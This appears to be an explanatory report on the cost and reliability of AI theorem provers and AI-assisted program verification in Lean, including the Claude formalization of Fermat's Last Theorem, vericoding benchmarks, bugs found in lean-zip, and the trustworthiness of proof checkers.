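The most useful measure is the cost per verified proof, which is the total spent running the model on a set of problems, including failed attempts, divided by the number of proofs the checker accepts. If a prover spends $10 on each of ten problems and proves five, each proof costs $20. Moalla and colleagues, who built the simple prover loop h1, mostly report the average cost per problem attempted, which would be $10 here. They calculate costs by multiplying the tokens a model reads and writes by public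 prices, rather than reporting what anyone actually paid.

Neither figure includes the cost of training the model, the computers that run Lean, or the salaries of the people who design the harness. For guaranteed-safe AI, the largest omission is the cost of writing the formal statement, which a benchmark supplies for free but a safety project has to pay for.

Most papers on provers report the number of attempts instead of the cost in money. A pass@1 score counts the problems a prover solves in one attempt, and a pass@4 score counts those it solves at least once in four. These scores are a poor measure of cost because an attempt has no fixed size. One Goedel-Architect attempt allows up to 16 revisions of the proof plan, one AxProverBase attempt allows 50 rounds, and an h1 attempt can run to more than a thousand. Total token counts are only a little better, because providers charge much less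 for input they have recently processed and cached, and an output token can cost a hundred times as much as a cached input token.

Leaving out failures also distorts the price. In an invented example from Moalla and colleagues, an attempt finds a proof for $1 with probability 0.8, finds one for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. Successful attempts cost $12 on average, but including the money spent on failures raises the price to about $23 per proof. Running two attempts in parallel and stopping both at the first proof lowers it to about $10, because at least one of them will probably find a proof for $1.

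Real comparisons have the same problem. On five Erdős problems, h1 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, and its successes cost $121 on average. Counting failures, the average attempt cost $138, or about $167 per proof. The full AlphaProof Nexus system cost $317 per success, but that figure excludes its failed searches and the cost of running AlphaProof.

### Prices on PutnamBench

Moalla and colleagues collected these prices for PutnamBench, taking those for other systems from their developers:

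| Prover and main models | Solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash, lower budget | 75.6% | $0.46 |
| Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek V4 Flash, one attempt | 75.6% | $0.44 |
| h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash, full budget | 89.0% | $1.08 |
| Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, four attempts | 88.8% | $1.47 |
| h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | $6.32 |
| Goedel-Architect, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.5% | $5.80 |
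| h1, GPT-5.5 | 99.7% | $9.17 |
| Humanfia, GPT-5.5 | 99.7% | $44.60 |
| h1, GPT-5.5, with extra attempts at the last two problems | 100% | $17.86 |
| Aleph | 100% | $74 |

h1 cost $1.08 per problem attempted and proved 598 theorems, which comes to about $1.21 per proof. Moalla and colleagues compare this with Goedel-Architect's $1.47 as if the two harnesses used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. That is only approximately right, because the $1.47 run also used the larger V4 Pro and started from proofs in ordinary language. The h1 price is also an estimate. The team ran DeepSeek on its own machines without recording cache use, and later estimated how much of the input a provider would have charged at the cached rate, which is one-fiftieth of the normal rate. At the lower score, the two systems cost practically the same. It is more certain that either harness can prove most undergraduate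 competition problems for about a dollar each.

Cost comparisons for problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition need similar caution. Numina's developers built a special workflow for it, in which a coordinator gave parts of the proof to other agents, and set a budget of up to $1,000. With GPT-5.2 alone, h1 proved the same statement for $81.52. Numina's developers did not report how much of their budget they spent, so the saving is unknown.

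### Better models, better harnesses, cheaper tokens

A proof can become cheaper because the model improves, the harness wastes less of the model's work, or the provider lowers its prices. Moalla and colleagues' appendices make it possible to partly separate these causes.

Changing the model while keeping the same harness can cut the cost per problem severalfold. On the twelve 2025 Putnam problems, h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 proved eleven at an average of $25.97 a problem. With Opus 4.8 it proved all twelve at $7.87. The two models have identical token prices, so the newer one needed less computation. Some of the gain may come from memory, because solutions to these problems were public by the time the later models appeared. On IMO 2026, which is a cleaner test, h1 solved all six problems with both Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $54.37 a problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at $8.07, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens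 cost two and a half times as much.

Harnesses matter about as much. With the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, AxProverBase spent $17.39 per problem on a set of 100, and h1 spent $9.00. h1 also proved far more of them, so its cost per proof was about $13, compared with about $97 for AxProverBase. AxProverBase's complete rewrites took about 6 million output tokens per problem, while h1's small edits took 0.6 million. h1 used over five times as much input, but most of it was cached. On one problem from 1972, AxProverBase spent $20.01 and ran 287 compilations without finding a proof, while h1 found one for $0.15.

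Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro think longer before each step lowered its average cost from $20.63 to $5.34 a problem and raised its score from 89 to 99, because far fewer of its compilations failed. When a problem has several candidate answers, a standard pipeline tries to prove each one separately. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained small provers to consider all the candidates at once and prove whichever they could. On 630 school-level and competition problems, this matched the standard pipeline's success rate with about a sixth of the output tokens.

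DeepMind's prover agent solved 66 of 100 research problems from Formal Conjectures with a limit of $100 per problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 also solved 66 at a limit of $25, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it did so at a limit below $9. The reduction from $100 to $25 probably comes from the harness, since Moalla and colleagues infer that DeepMind's agent also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, though DeepMind has not named the model. The further reduction comes from the change of model. These figures are again spending limits, so actual costs may have been lower. Including spending on unsolved problems, the average cost per proof was at most about $152, $38 and $14 respectively.

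Falling token prices explain none of this, because Moalla and colleagues apply a fixed price list. The list contains no price history, but it shows that Anthropic charges the same for Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and that OpenAI charges more than twice as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as for the older GPT-5.2. Buyers can, however, choose a cheaper model. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5, and is enough for most of PutnamBench.

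These figures are a weak basis for estimating an annual rate of decline in cost. An earlier prover, Hilbert, solved 70% of PutnamBench at an estimated $244 a problem, while h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 69.5% at $0.40, about 600 times less. But Hilbert's developers did not track costs for that run, and Goedel-Architect's developers estimated the $244 from other statistics. The comparison with Aleph is somewhat better. In November 2025 Aleph had solved about 76% of the benchmark at $23 per solved problem, and by the summer of 2026 h1 could reach the same share for about $0.61. That is a nearly fortyfold fall in nine months, but the model, the harness and the developer all changed, and Aleph's developers may have cared more about solving many problems than about keeping costs down.

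Other pairs show little or no fall in cost. Humanfia's developers reported $44.60 a problem with GPT-5.5 and $44.50 with GPT-5.6 Sol, although the newer model also solved the last two problems. The better-controlled comparisons, where only the model or only the harness changed, mostly show costs falling by a factor of three to seven. They establish the direction and rough size of individual improvements, but not how often such improvements occur. Estimating a yearly rate would require running one harness repeatedly on the same problems, using models released at different dates and the prices charged at each date.

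### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Competition proofs are short and independent of one another, whereas a proof about a real system would probably be long and build on many intermediate results. The largest test of AI provers on such work is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, is 129 pages long and depends on a large body of earlier mathematics, little of which had been formalized in Lean.

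In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began in the early hours of 7 August, and Claude proved the last open step at ten in the evening on 17 August. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the rest, following a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from earlier human projects. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib.

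Claude's first attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform the team adopted next. Material from these attempts still makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

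The platform, Prove2Me, keeps a graph of theorem statements. Each statement, called a card, is a separate unit of work, and links show which other cards its proof relies on. An agent may prove a card by assuming the statements below it, even if nobody has proved them yet. The unproved statements then become tasks for other agents, and once all of them have proofs, the platform marks the card above as proved. This applies the method of leaving a `sorry` and returning to it later across tens of thousands of files. The graph must not contain loops, or two theorems could each depend on the other and neither would have a real proof.

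The graph also made parallel work more efficient. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean can check a new proof against the statements it uses without recompiling all the proofs beneath them. Plain-language descriptions of the statements let agents search for results they can reuse. Before work on a card began, other agents usually checked whether its statement was true, since agents could spend any amount of computation on a false statement without proving it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing a case instead of calculating it, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

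This experience seems at odds with the success of h1's simple loop. Scale probably explains the difference, since a single model can keep track of one file but not 30,000 theorems. Anthropic's account doesn't establish that the platform alone turned failure into success, because the successful run also used a new harness and nobody ran a controlled comparison. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* nevertheless treats the platform as the only thing that changed.

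The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the Mazur argument, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because an earlier proof already contained most of the difficult part. Early cost estimates for a large verification project could be wrong by similar factors, in either direction.

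### What the Fermat proof cost

Anthropic reports that the run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web puts the price of Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the tokens would cost about $300,000, or about $10 per theorem and a little over two cents per line.

This sum is an illustration at list price, not a record of spending. Anthropic presumably spent less running the model than it would charge a customer. But the sum leaves out input tokens, which can be the larger part of the bill. In the comparison with Gemini 3 Flash, output made up 34% of h1's spending and 89% of AxProverBase's. If the Fermat run's share was between these, the full token bill at list price would be roughly $340,000 to $880,000. That would still omit the cost of the computers that compiled the proofs, the staff, developing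 Prove2Me, training the model, Mathlib and the other human work on which the proof builds, and apparently the failed attempts.

The natural comparison is with Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) describes it as a five-year project to teach Lean a modern proof. Buzzard's grant, worth £1 million according to The Next Web, runs from October 2024 to September 2029. Even $880,000 is less than that. But Buzzard has publicly wondered whether Anthropic spent more, and Anthropic has not published a total.

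The two projects also have different goals. By 2029, Buzzard's team aims to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s, which it assumes for now. It did not promise a complete proof by then. People review every change, and the general parts go into Mathlib for others to use. *FLT*, a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, notes that Claude's proof follows the 1995 route, while Buzzard is formalizing a modern one. Eleven days is the time Claude took to produce a complete proof, so comparing it with five years doesn't show that Claude did five years of the Imperial team's work.

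Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn nothing new from the proof, since he already put the chance that Wiles was right at 99.9%. But he calls it an extraordinary demonstration of formalization. The agents worked through thousands of pages of literature, and he concludes that machine-written Lean is now robust enough to build on. He also expects mathematicians to start formalizing new research as they produce it.

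His second point matters more for guaranteed-safe AI. Proofs about software or physical systems will also need long chains of supporting theory that nobody has formalized, and here AI agents supplied such a chain almost unaided. But they had a correct proof to follow, written for human readers and studied for three decades, and no one has a comparable proof that a powerful AI system is safe.

A smaller experiment suggests that such projects need not cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anthropic researchers used Prove2Me and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

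### Where proofs remain expensive

Average prices conceal a steep rise towards the end of a benchmark. The h1 figures for GPT-5.5 on PutnamBench make it possible to calculate what each further group of proofs cost:

| Problems solved in total | Added in this step | Extra spending per added proof |
|---|---|---|
| 588 | 588 | $6 |
| 642 | 54 | $17 |
| 670 | 28 | $61 |
| 672 | 2 | $2,900 |

A safety argument can't leave out its hardest lemmas, so its total cost may depend mostly on a few proofs like these.

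A large budget does not always produce a proof. The eleven failed h1 attempts at the group theory theorem that MerLean proved cost $6,000 in total. Someone paying for the proof would have done better to switch to MerLean or wait for a newer model than to keep trying with h1.

The average cost per proof also depends on which theorems are proved, so a better prover can appear more expensive because it proves harder ones. On the graduate-level theorems of FormalQualBench, h1 with Opus 4.7 proved eight within four hours each, at an average of $18.14 per success. Without the time limit, it proved nine, and the average rose to $43.92. With the better Opus 4.8, it proved 13, and the average rose to $49.46 because the additional theorems were harder.

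What counts as one theorem is somewhat arbitrary. The Fermat proof contains about 533,000 small lemmas inside its 29,511 main theorems. Counting the lemmas as theorems too would lower the cost per theorem from $10 to about 50 cents, but the total cost would be the same.

Trying to prove false statements also adds to the cost, because developers will spend their whole budget and learn little unless the prover finds a disproof. The nearest equivalent in the h1 experiments is the run on open problems, where the cost of the eight problems h1 settled must include the searches on the other 228.

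Checking the Fermat proof takes far less work than finding it, which took dozens of agents eleven days, but checking a proof of this size is no longer trivial. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gibibytes of memory. The Next Web reports Buzzard's finding that the build takes nearly twenty times as long as Mathlib's. Anyone who depends on the proof must repeat some of the build when the code changes.

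Maintenance may turn out to be the larger burden. About two weeks after the run, the Anthropic team asked Claude to assess its own proof, and Anthropic published parts of the answer. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed about 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. About two in five theorem statements in the files repeat a statement made elsewhere, and more than 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma. These figures come from Claude, but anyone with the published files can check them.

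Much of this bulk comes from how the agents worked. They proved cards in isolation, which made it easy to work in parallel but gave them little reason to tidy up shared material. The untidiness hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement will never change and one successful check is enough. But a safety specification would change, and so would the world model whenever its makers found an error. Cheap provers could redo the affected proofs, but they would have to do so after every change, and duplicated code would give them more to repair.

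Human attention is even scarcer. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has around 3,000 open proposals for changes, that it does not accept AI reviews, and that its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code. None of Claude's 13 million lines can enter the library in their present form. People can trust a checked proof without reading it, but they have to read its definitions to reuse them in a later safety argument, and cheaper tokens don't speed up that reading.

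## Experiments in proving programs correct

A proof about a program is the closest thing we have to a proof about an AI system, but a prover that does well at mathematics may not do well at programs. Competition problems use definitions from Mathlib, which every prover has been trained on, whereas each software project has its own definitions. *lf-lean* (Gross, Saraswat and colleagues, 2026), Theorem Labs' account of a large translation project, adds that proofs about software need more brute-force case analysis and depend on more of the surrounding code.

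### What proof cost before AI

The usual yardstick is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). Its developers used Isabelle to prove that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave as specified. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a short summary article, puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of C.

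seL4 was expensive even for verified software. Theorem Labs surveyed large verification projects published between 2008 and 2022 and found a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year, nearly six times seL4's rate of 435. The projects used different languages and proved different properties, so the median is rough. At either rate, verifying a program of a million lines would take centuries of expert labour.

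### Proving existing code and vericoding

An AI system can prove that an existing program meets a specification, or it can write both the program and the proof from the specification alone. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues named the second task vericoding in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). Vericoding is easier in one respect, because the AI can choose a program that is convenient to reason about and change it when the proof gets stuck. An existing program may contain a bug, in which case no proof exists.

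Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. One of the Lean tasks concerns the addition of binary numbers. With different names, it looks like this:

```
def addBits (x y : List Int) : List Int := sorry

theorem addBits_correct (x y : List Int)
    (hx : IsBits x) (hy : IsBits y) :
    IsBits (addBits x y) ∧
    value (addBits x y) = value x + value y := by sorry
```

`IsBits` is true of a list that contains only zeros and ones, and `value` converts such a list into the number it represents. The AI must replace the first `sorry` with a program and the second with a proof.

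This specification fixes the result but not the method. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT thesis, includes an attempt at a similar task in which Claude Opus 4.7 converted both inputs into ordinary numbers, added them and converted the sum back. Such a program gives the right answer, but the task came from a set of cryptography algorithms that are meant to work on the digits directly.

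The benchmark covers three languages. In Dafny, and in Verus, which adds verification to the language Rust, the author of a program annotates it with facts such as loop invariants, which hold before and after every pass through a loop. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical formulas automatically, then searches for the rest of the proof. In Lean, the AI usually has to write more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models five attempts at most tasks, with the error messages from each failed attempt:

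| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus (Rust) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

People usually quote the figures in the right-hand column, though no single model reached them. The differences between languages also reflect how much of the proving the tools do. Verus requires proofs about machine-level details such as overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, while Dafny works with integers of unlimited size.

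In all three languages, the models wrote programs easily but struggled to prove them correct. They failed more often as their solutions got longer, even though most tasks need fewer than 100 lines. Some specifications were weak or mistranslated, so a successful proof did not always show that the program behaved as intended.

For existing code, Bursuc and colleagues used DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that lack the annotations the solver needs. The best single model completed 68% of them in June 2024 and 89% about a year later. The often-quoted 96% for 2025 again pools several models, so it is not comparable with the 68%.

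### Why the Lean scores were low

In 2025 the Lean results looked like evidence that mathematical skill doesn't carry over to verifying programs. ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved more than half of PutnamBench by August, while GPT-5 could verify fewer than one in five fairly simple programs in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suspected that the models had trained mostly on mathematical proofs. They also pointed out that a person writing Lean gets constant feedback, whereas the models they tested saw the state of the proof only five times.

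Yao tested how much the feedback mattered. He selected 423 Lean tasks: the 62 on big-number arithmetic, 189 from VERINA (a curated collection from Berkeley), and 172 from VerifiedCogen (a JetBrains collection). He first ran newer models in the original harness with reasoning switched off. Then he built a new harness in which a model could reason before answering, keep its earlier attempts and Lean's output in a single conversation, and search Mathlib.

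| Model and harness | Big numbers | VERINA | VerifiedCogen | All 423 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original harness (2025) | 12.9% | 14.3% | 34.9% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4, original harness, no reasoning | 9.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4, new harness, 10 model calls | 19.4% | 60.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the whole set with 50 calls per task. GPT-5.4-mini, which had solved nothing in the original harness, solved 36.6% with 10 calls.

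This 95% is not directly comparable with the 27% from 2025, because Yao left out tasks whose specifications came from informal sources or unreliable collections, and some of those were among the hardest. In one such group, based on documentation for the numerical library NumPy, all nine models together had solved only 7.6% of the tasks. The experiment also introduced reasoning, memory and search at the same time, so it does not show which of them helped most. Max Tegmark supervised the thesis and co-wrote both the benchmark and the original paper on guaranteed-safe AI, which is a possible conflict of interest.

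Even so, the comparison on the same 423 tasks is strong evidence that the old scores were a poor measure of what models could prove. Scores rose for the same reason as in mathematics, where the h1 loop let a model continue with Lean's feedback. Ten calls per task cost only $65 in total, at list prices and assuming that cached input was free, and produced about 255 verified programs, or 26 cents each. The original harness cost about 23 cents per success but left most tasks unsolved.

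Yao also tried having one agent direct several others. This solved more medium-difficulty tasks with fewer tokens, but a single uninterrupted loop did better on the hardest tasks. Skill at mathematical proof seems to carry over to proving programs correct when the programs are short and self-contained and the specification is supplied.

### lean-zip: what the theorem covers

The lean-zip experiment tested AI on a real library with a published standard by having Claude convert zlib into Lean. Kim Morrison ran it at the organisation that develops Lean, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes it in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved a set of properties about the code. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it behaves like the readable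 one, was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

The main result, the round-trip theorem, is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. It applies only to inputs of less than one gigabyte, a limit zlib doesn't have. Claude used "fuel", a counter that caps the number of steps so that Lean can verify that a computation ends, and the limit ensures that the counter doesn't run out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

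The theorem also relates the compressor and decompressor only to each other. Two functions that used a private format no other program could read would satisfy it. De Moura's evidence that lean-zip behaves like the original library is that it passed the library's tests, so the argument still relies partly on ordinary testing.

### The two bugs in lean-zip

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), a blogger describes having a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip over a weekend. (He says ten agents built lean-zip, while de Moura refers to one.) He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million runs, and wrote 48 hostile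 files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses of zlib.

The search found a denial-of-service vulnerability, meaning a way to make the program unusable. A ZIP archive contains a header that gives the size of each compressed file. lean-zip's archive reader requested that much memory without comparing the stated size with the actual size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The agents that built lean-zip had proved theorems about compression and decompression, but none about the archive reader.

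The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, 24 of them for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then reads a file into that space as though it were enormous, and data can spill into neighbouring memory, which is a classic security hole. The fault existed in every version of Lean 4 up to at least 11 April 2026, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote. It was not in the kernel's rules for accepting proofs.

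In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the fault in the archive reader exposed a gap in the specification, while the runtime was part of the world model, which the proof assumed was correct. Better proof search aimed at the round-trip theorem would not have revealed either fault. Proofs that take less effort could still help with the archive reader, because they make it more practical to specify and verify that too. Repairing the runtime, however, required someone to examine a layer beneath the proof.

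Claude found no memory faults in the verified code itself. The blogger compares this with a 2011 study by Yang and colleagues, who ran random tests on CompCert, a C compiler verified by people. They found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

The round-trip theorem only partly explains how well lean-zip did under fuzzing, though. It covers files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas fuzzers mostly try damaged or hostile files. Claude attributed the absence of memory faults to Lean's type system, which rules out many such errors in any program written in Lean. An unverified Lean version of zlib might have done equally well, but the blogger had none to compare.

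### lf-lean: specifications generated from code

When someone translates a program into another language, the old program can serve as the specification for the new one. Theorem Labs used this idea to translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and logic, from Rocq into Lean. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of guaranteed-safe AI with the same structure, a translation from C to Rust.

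The company built a tool, rocq-dove, that reads a piece of Rocq code and generates the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. AI agents write the Lean version, and another program converts it back into Rocq so that both versions are in the same language. The agents must then prove in Rocq that the two are equivalent. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the generated theorem and uses no forbidden assumptions. People therefore had to define equivalence only once, instead of writing a separate specification for each of the 1,276 statements.

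Two data types are equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back without loss. For theorem statements, rocq-dove also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond, so that a function in one version gives equivalent results to its counterpart whenever the inputs are equivalent. Without this requirement, any two true statements would be equivalent, and "True" would count as a correct translation of "my compiler is correct".

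Without human help, the models translated and verified 1,237 of the 1,276 statements, or 97%. Six of the rest were very difficult and blocked the other 33. A member of the team solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the 33.

Theorem Labs calculates that people would have needed about 2.75 person-years for the whole job, including 2.5 for the proofs, and concludes from this estimate that verification was more than 350 times faster. The company says it applied the median rate of 2,558 lines per person-year to about 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 years. The 2.5 years roughly fits the 6,000 lines of original Rocq, which are the better lines to count because the median measures code verified, not proof written. But the median comes from kernels, compilers and similar projects, so it may be a poor guide to textbook exercises. The 15 hours also exclude the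 work of building rocq-dove and the agents' harness.

The length of a proof is now a poor measure of what has been verified. The lf-lean proofs are slightly longer than the 200,000-line seL4 proof, but they cover a textbook whose statements average about five lines each. Models write long proofs easily, and there is little incentive to shorten them.

The project is more informative about the effect of size. Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. When a model tried to translate a statement together with its dependencies, the success rate fell to about a third with each additional dependency, and no model succeeded with more than nine. Theorem Labs solved this by giving the models the already verified parts as fixed interfaces, which they could rely on without proving again.

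Long statements remained hard. The team rated difficulty by how much computation a statement had needed, and 93% of statements with two to four new lines were easy, compared with 50% at 14 to 16 lines and none at 20 or more. Most software isn't already divided into small steps, as textbooks are, so somebody has to find the divisions before this method can work.

### When AI also chooses the properties

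*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub workflow in which agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human labour. Across three real codebases, the agents proved more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems is weak evidence, since agents that choose their own theorems can choose easy ones. The bugs are better evidence, because a person can confirm them by running the program.

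Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) gives figures on how well a model can infer what programmers intended their code to do. A tool called Aeneas translated Rust code from 57 repositories into Lean, and Leanstral inferred properties that the code was meant to satisfy. It made four attempts to prove each property and, if they failed, four attempts to prove its negation. Of the 47 properties flagged as violated, 11 pointed to genuine bugs, five of which nobody had reported on GitHub.

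One of the bugs was in a function that decodes signed numbers. It added one to its input, and the sum overflowed when the input was the largest 64-bit number. In debug mode the program crashed, and in the released version it silently returned a wrong result. A tester could easily miss a failure that affects one input out of 2⁶⁴.

The other 36 alarms were false. If Lean accepted a proof that the code violates a property, the fault presumably lay in the property Leanstral had guessed or in the translation from Rust. The share of wrong guesses among all the properties may be lower than three-quarters, because wrong guesses are more likely than right ones to conflict with working code. Someone had to go through all 47 alarms to decide which ones mattered. For a bug search, finding eleven real faults is worth that effort. A safety guarantee would require checking whether the properties Leanstral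 did prove were the ones its users cared about.

The experiments therefore differ mainly in where the specification came from:

| Experiment | Who wrote the program | Where the specification came from |
|---|---|---|
| Yao's Lean tests | AI | People, through existing benchmarks, with some machine translation |
| lean-zip | AI, converting zlib | Properties stated during the project, for a format with a public standard |
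| lf-lean | AI, translating a textbook | A generator that people designed, applied to the original code |
| Lean Squad | Existing codebases | AI |
| Leanstral's bug search | Existing repositories | AI, guessing from the code |

Automated provers can also prove properties other than correct output. Leanstral proved that insertion and deletion in an AVL tree, a data structure that keeps itself balanced, take time proportional to the logarithm of the number of entries. For insertion, the bound was 48 steps per level of the tree plus a constant. The implementation counted its own steps, so Leanstral could prove the time bounds in Lean. The proof took 2.7 million tokens.

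Security against timing attacks is harder to express formally. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a program takes to run, even when all its outputs are correct. De Moura notes that proving a program secure against such attacks requires a formal language that describes timing and memory access at a low level. A theorem about inputs and outputs, like lean-zip's, cannot rule out a timing attack, no matter how easily AI can prove the theorem.

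### Size, concurrency and changing code

After single functions, the next test is repositories with many files. *Vero* (2026) presents 43 multi-module Lean projects in which agents must write both code and proofs. It concludes that agents have more trouble organising the whole repository than proving individual steps. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes 500 unproved statements from real Lean projects and keeps the surrounding files, because the proofs depend on chains of definitions that exist nowhere else. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, separates the self-contained tasks of the vericoding benchmark from those in Dalek Bench, where a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing repository.

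Mistral AI's results suggest that working within a larger project makes proving harder, even in pure mathematics. Within eight attempts, Leanstral solved 87% of PutnamBench but only 43.2% of FLTEval, a set of tasks based on real changes to Buzzard's Fermat project. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6% on the same tasks. FLTEval's mathematics may be harder, but a prover working in the project must also find and use other people's unfinished definitions. A prover for a large program would face the same problem.

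Anthropic's agents had already written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. De Moura cites the compiler and says AI could not yet prove it correct. Agents later completed the far longer Fermat proof, so length alone probably doesn't explain this, but for that proof they had a published argument to follow. With a new program, someone must first work out what each part guarantees to the others, and Vero's results suggest that agents now struggle with this step.

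Concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once, are even harder to prove correct because their steps can interleave in so many ways. Two processes of ten steps each can run in 184,756 different orders, and a third ten-step process raises the number above five trillion. A proof avoids listing these orders by using an invariant, a property that holds after every possible step, but finding a strong enough one is often the difficult part.

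Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore built Veil, a Lean tool for verifying protocols that coordinate many computers. It either gives a full proof that a protocol has a given property or shows a sequence of events that violates the property. The group used Veil to verify Rabia, a protocol for reaching agreement, for any number of computers, and found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier formal verification. De Moura reports that Claude Code can find most of the invariants for simpler protocols within minutes, but this is much weaker evidence than a benchmark score would be. *Vero* contains no concurrent protocols, because the existing formalizations were too hard to move into Lean at a reasonable size. Results on sequential code are therefore weak evidence about systems of many interacting AI agents.

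Real programs also change after someone has verified them. De Moura warns that proofs found by automatic solvers often break when the solver is updated, or when a developer rewrites a specification in an equivalent form. Dafny relies on such a solver, so its proofs may not last as long as those in other languages, even though AI scores highest at producing them.

Lean proofs may break less easily because they record more of the argument explicitly, but the upgrade of the Fermat proof showed that they do break. A more hopeful example comes from Microsoft, which is verifying the Rust code of its cryptographic library SymCrypt while its engineers write it and continue to add optimisations for particular processors. Lean's developers report that the proofs adapt to the rewrites, but their account is not independent, since the project showcases Lean. An independent test would change a verified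 program repeatedly and record how often AI could repair the proofs and at what cost. Vero's creators have left such maintenance tasks for future work.

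## Tests of whether the proof checker can be trusted

All of these experiments count a proof as correct once a checker accepts it. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on the checker even more than mathematics does, because the AI system that wrote the proof may be untrustworthy. If a proof assistant has a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a false statement, an unsafe system could obtain a certificate that looks valid. For years people found very few such bugs in Lean, but in 2026 AI models found several within weeks. In November of that year, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read.

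### What a user of Lean has to trust

The lowest layer is the logic, the rules for which steps a proof may take. If the rules contradicted one another, even a program that applied them flawlessly would accept false theorems. Lean's logic is a dependent type theory, which treats every statement as a type and every proof as an object of that type. Logicians justify the rules by interpreting them in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so that a contradiction in Lean's logic would also be one in set theory.

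Much of the complexity comes from inductive types, such as the natural numbers, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For each new type, the kernel must generate the rules for reasoning about its members. This is harder when the type is nested inside another, as with a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees.

Lean's official kernel, which implements the logic, is written in C++. It relies on Lean's runtime to manage memory and on an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on very large numbers. An error in either can make a check give the wrong result even if the kernel's own code is correct. The memory fault that fuzzing exposed in lean-zip was in the runtime.

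Lean's compiler is normally outside the trusted base, but a proof that uses the tactic `native_decide` adds it, because the tactic runs a compiled program and takes the result as fact. Lean records this as an extra axiom, which anyone can see by listing the proof's axioms.

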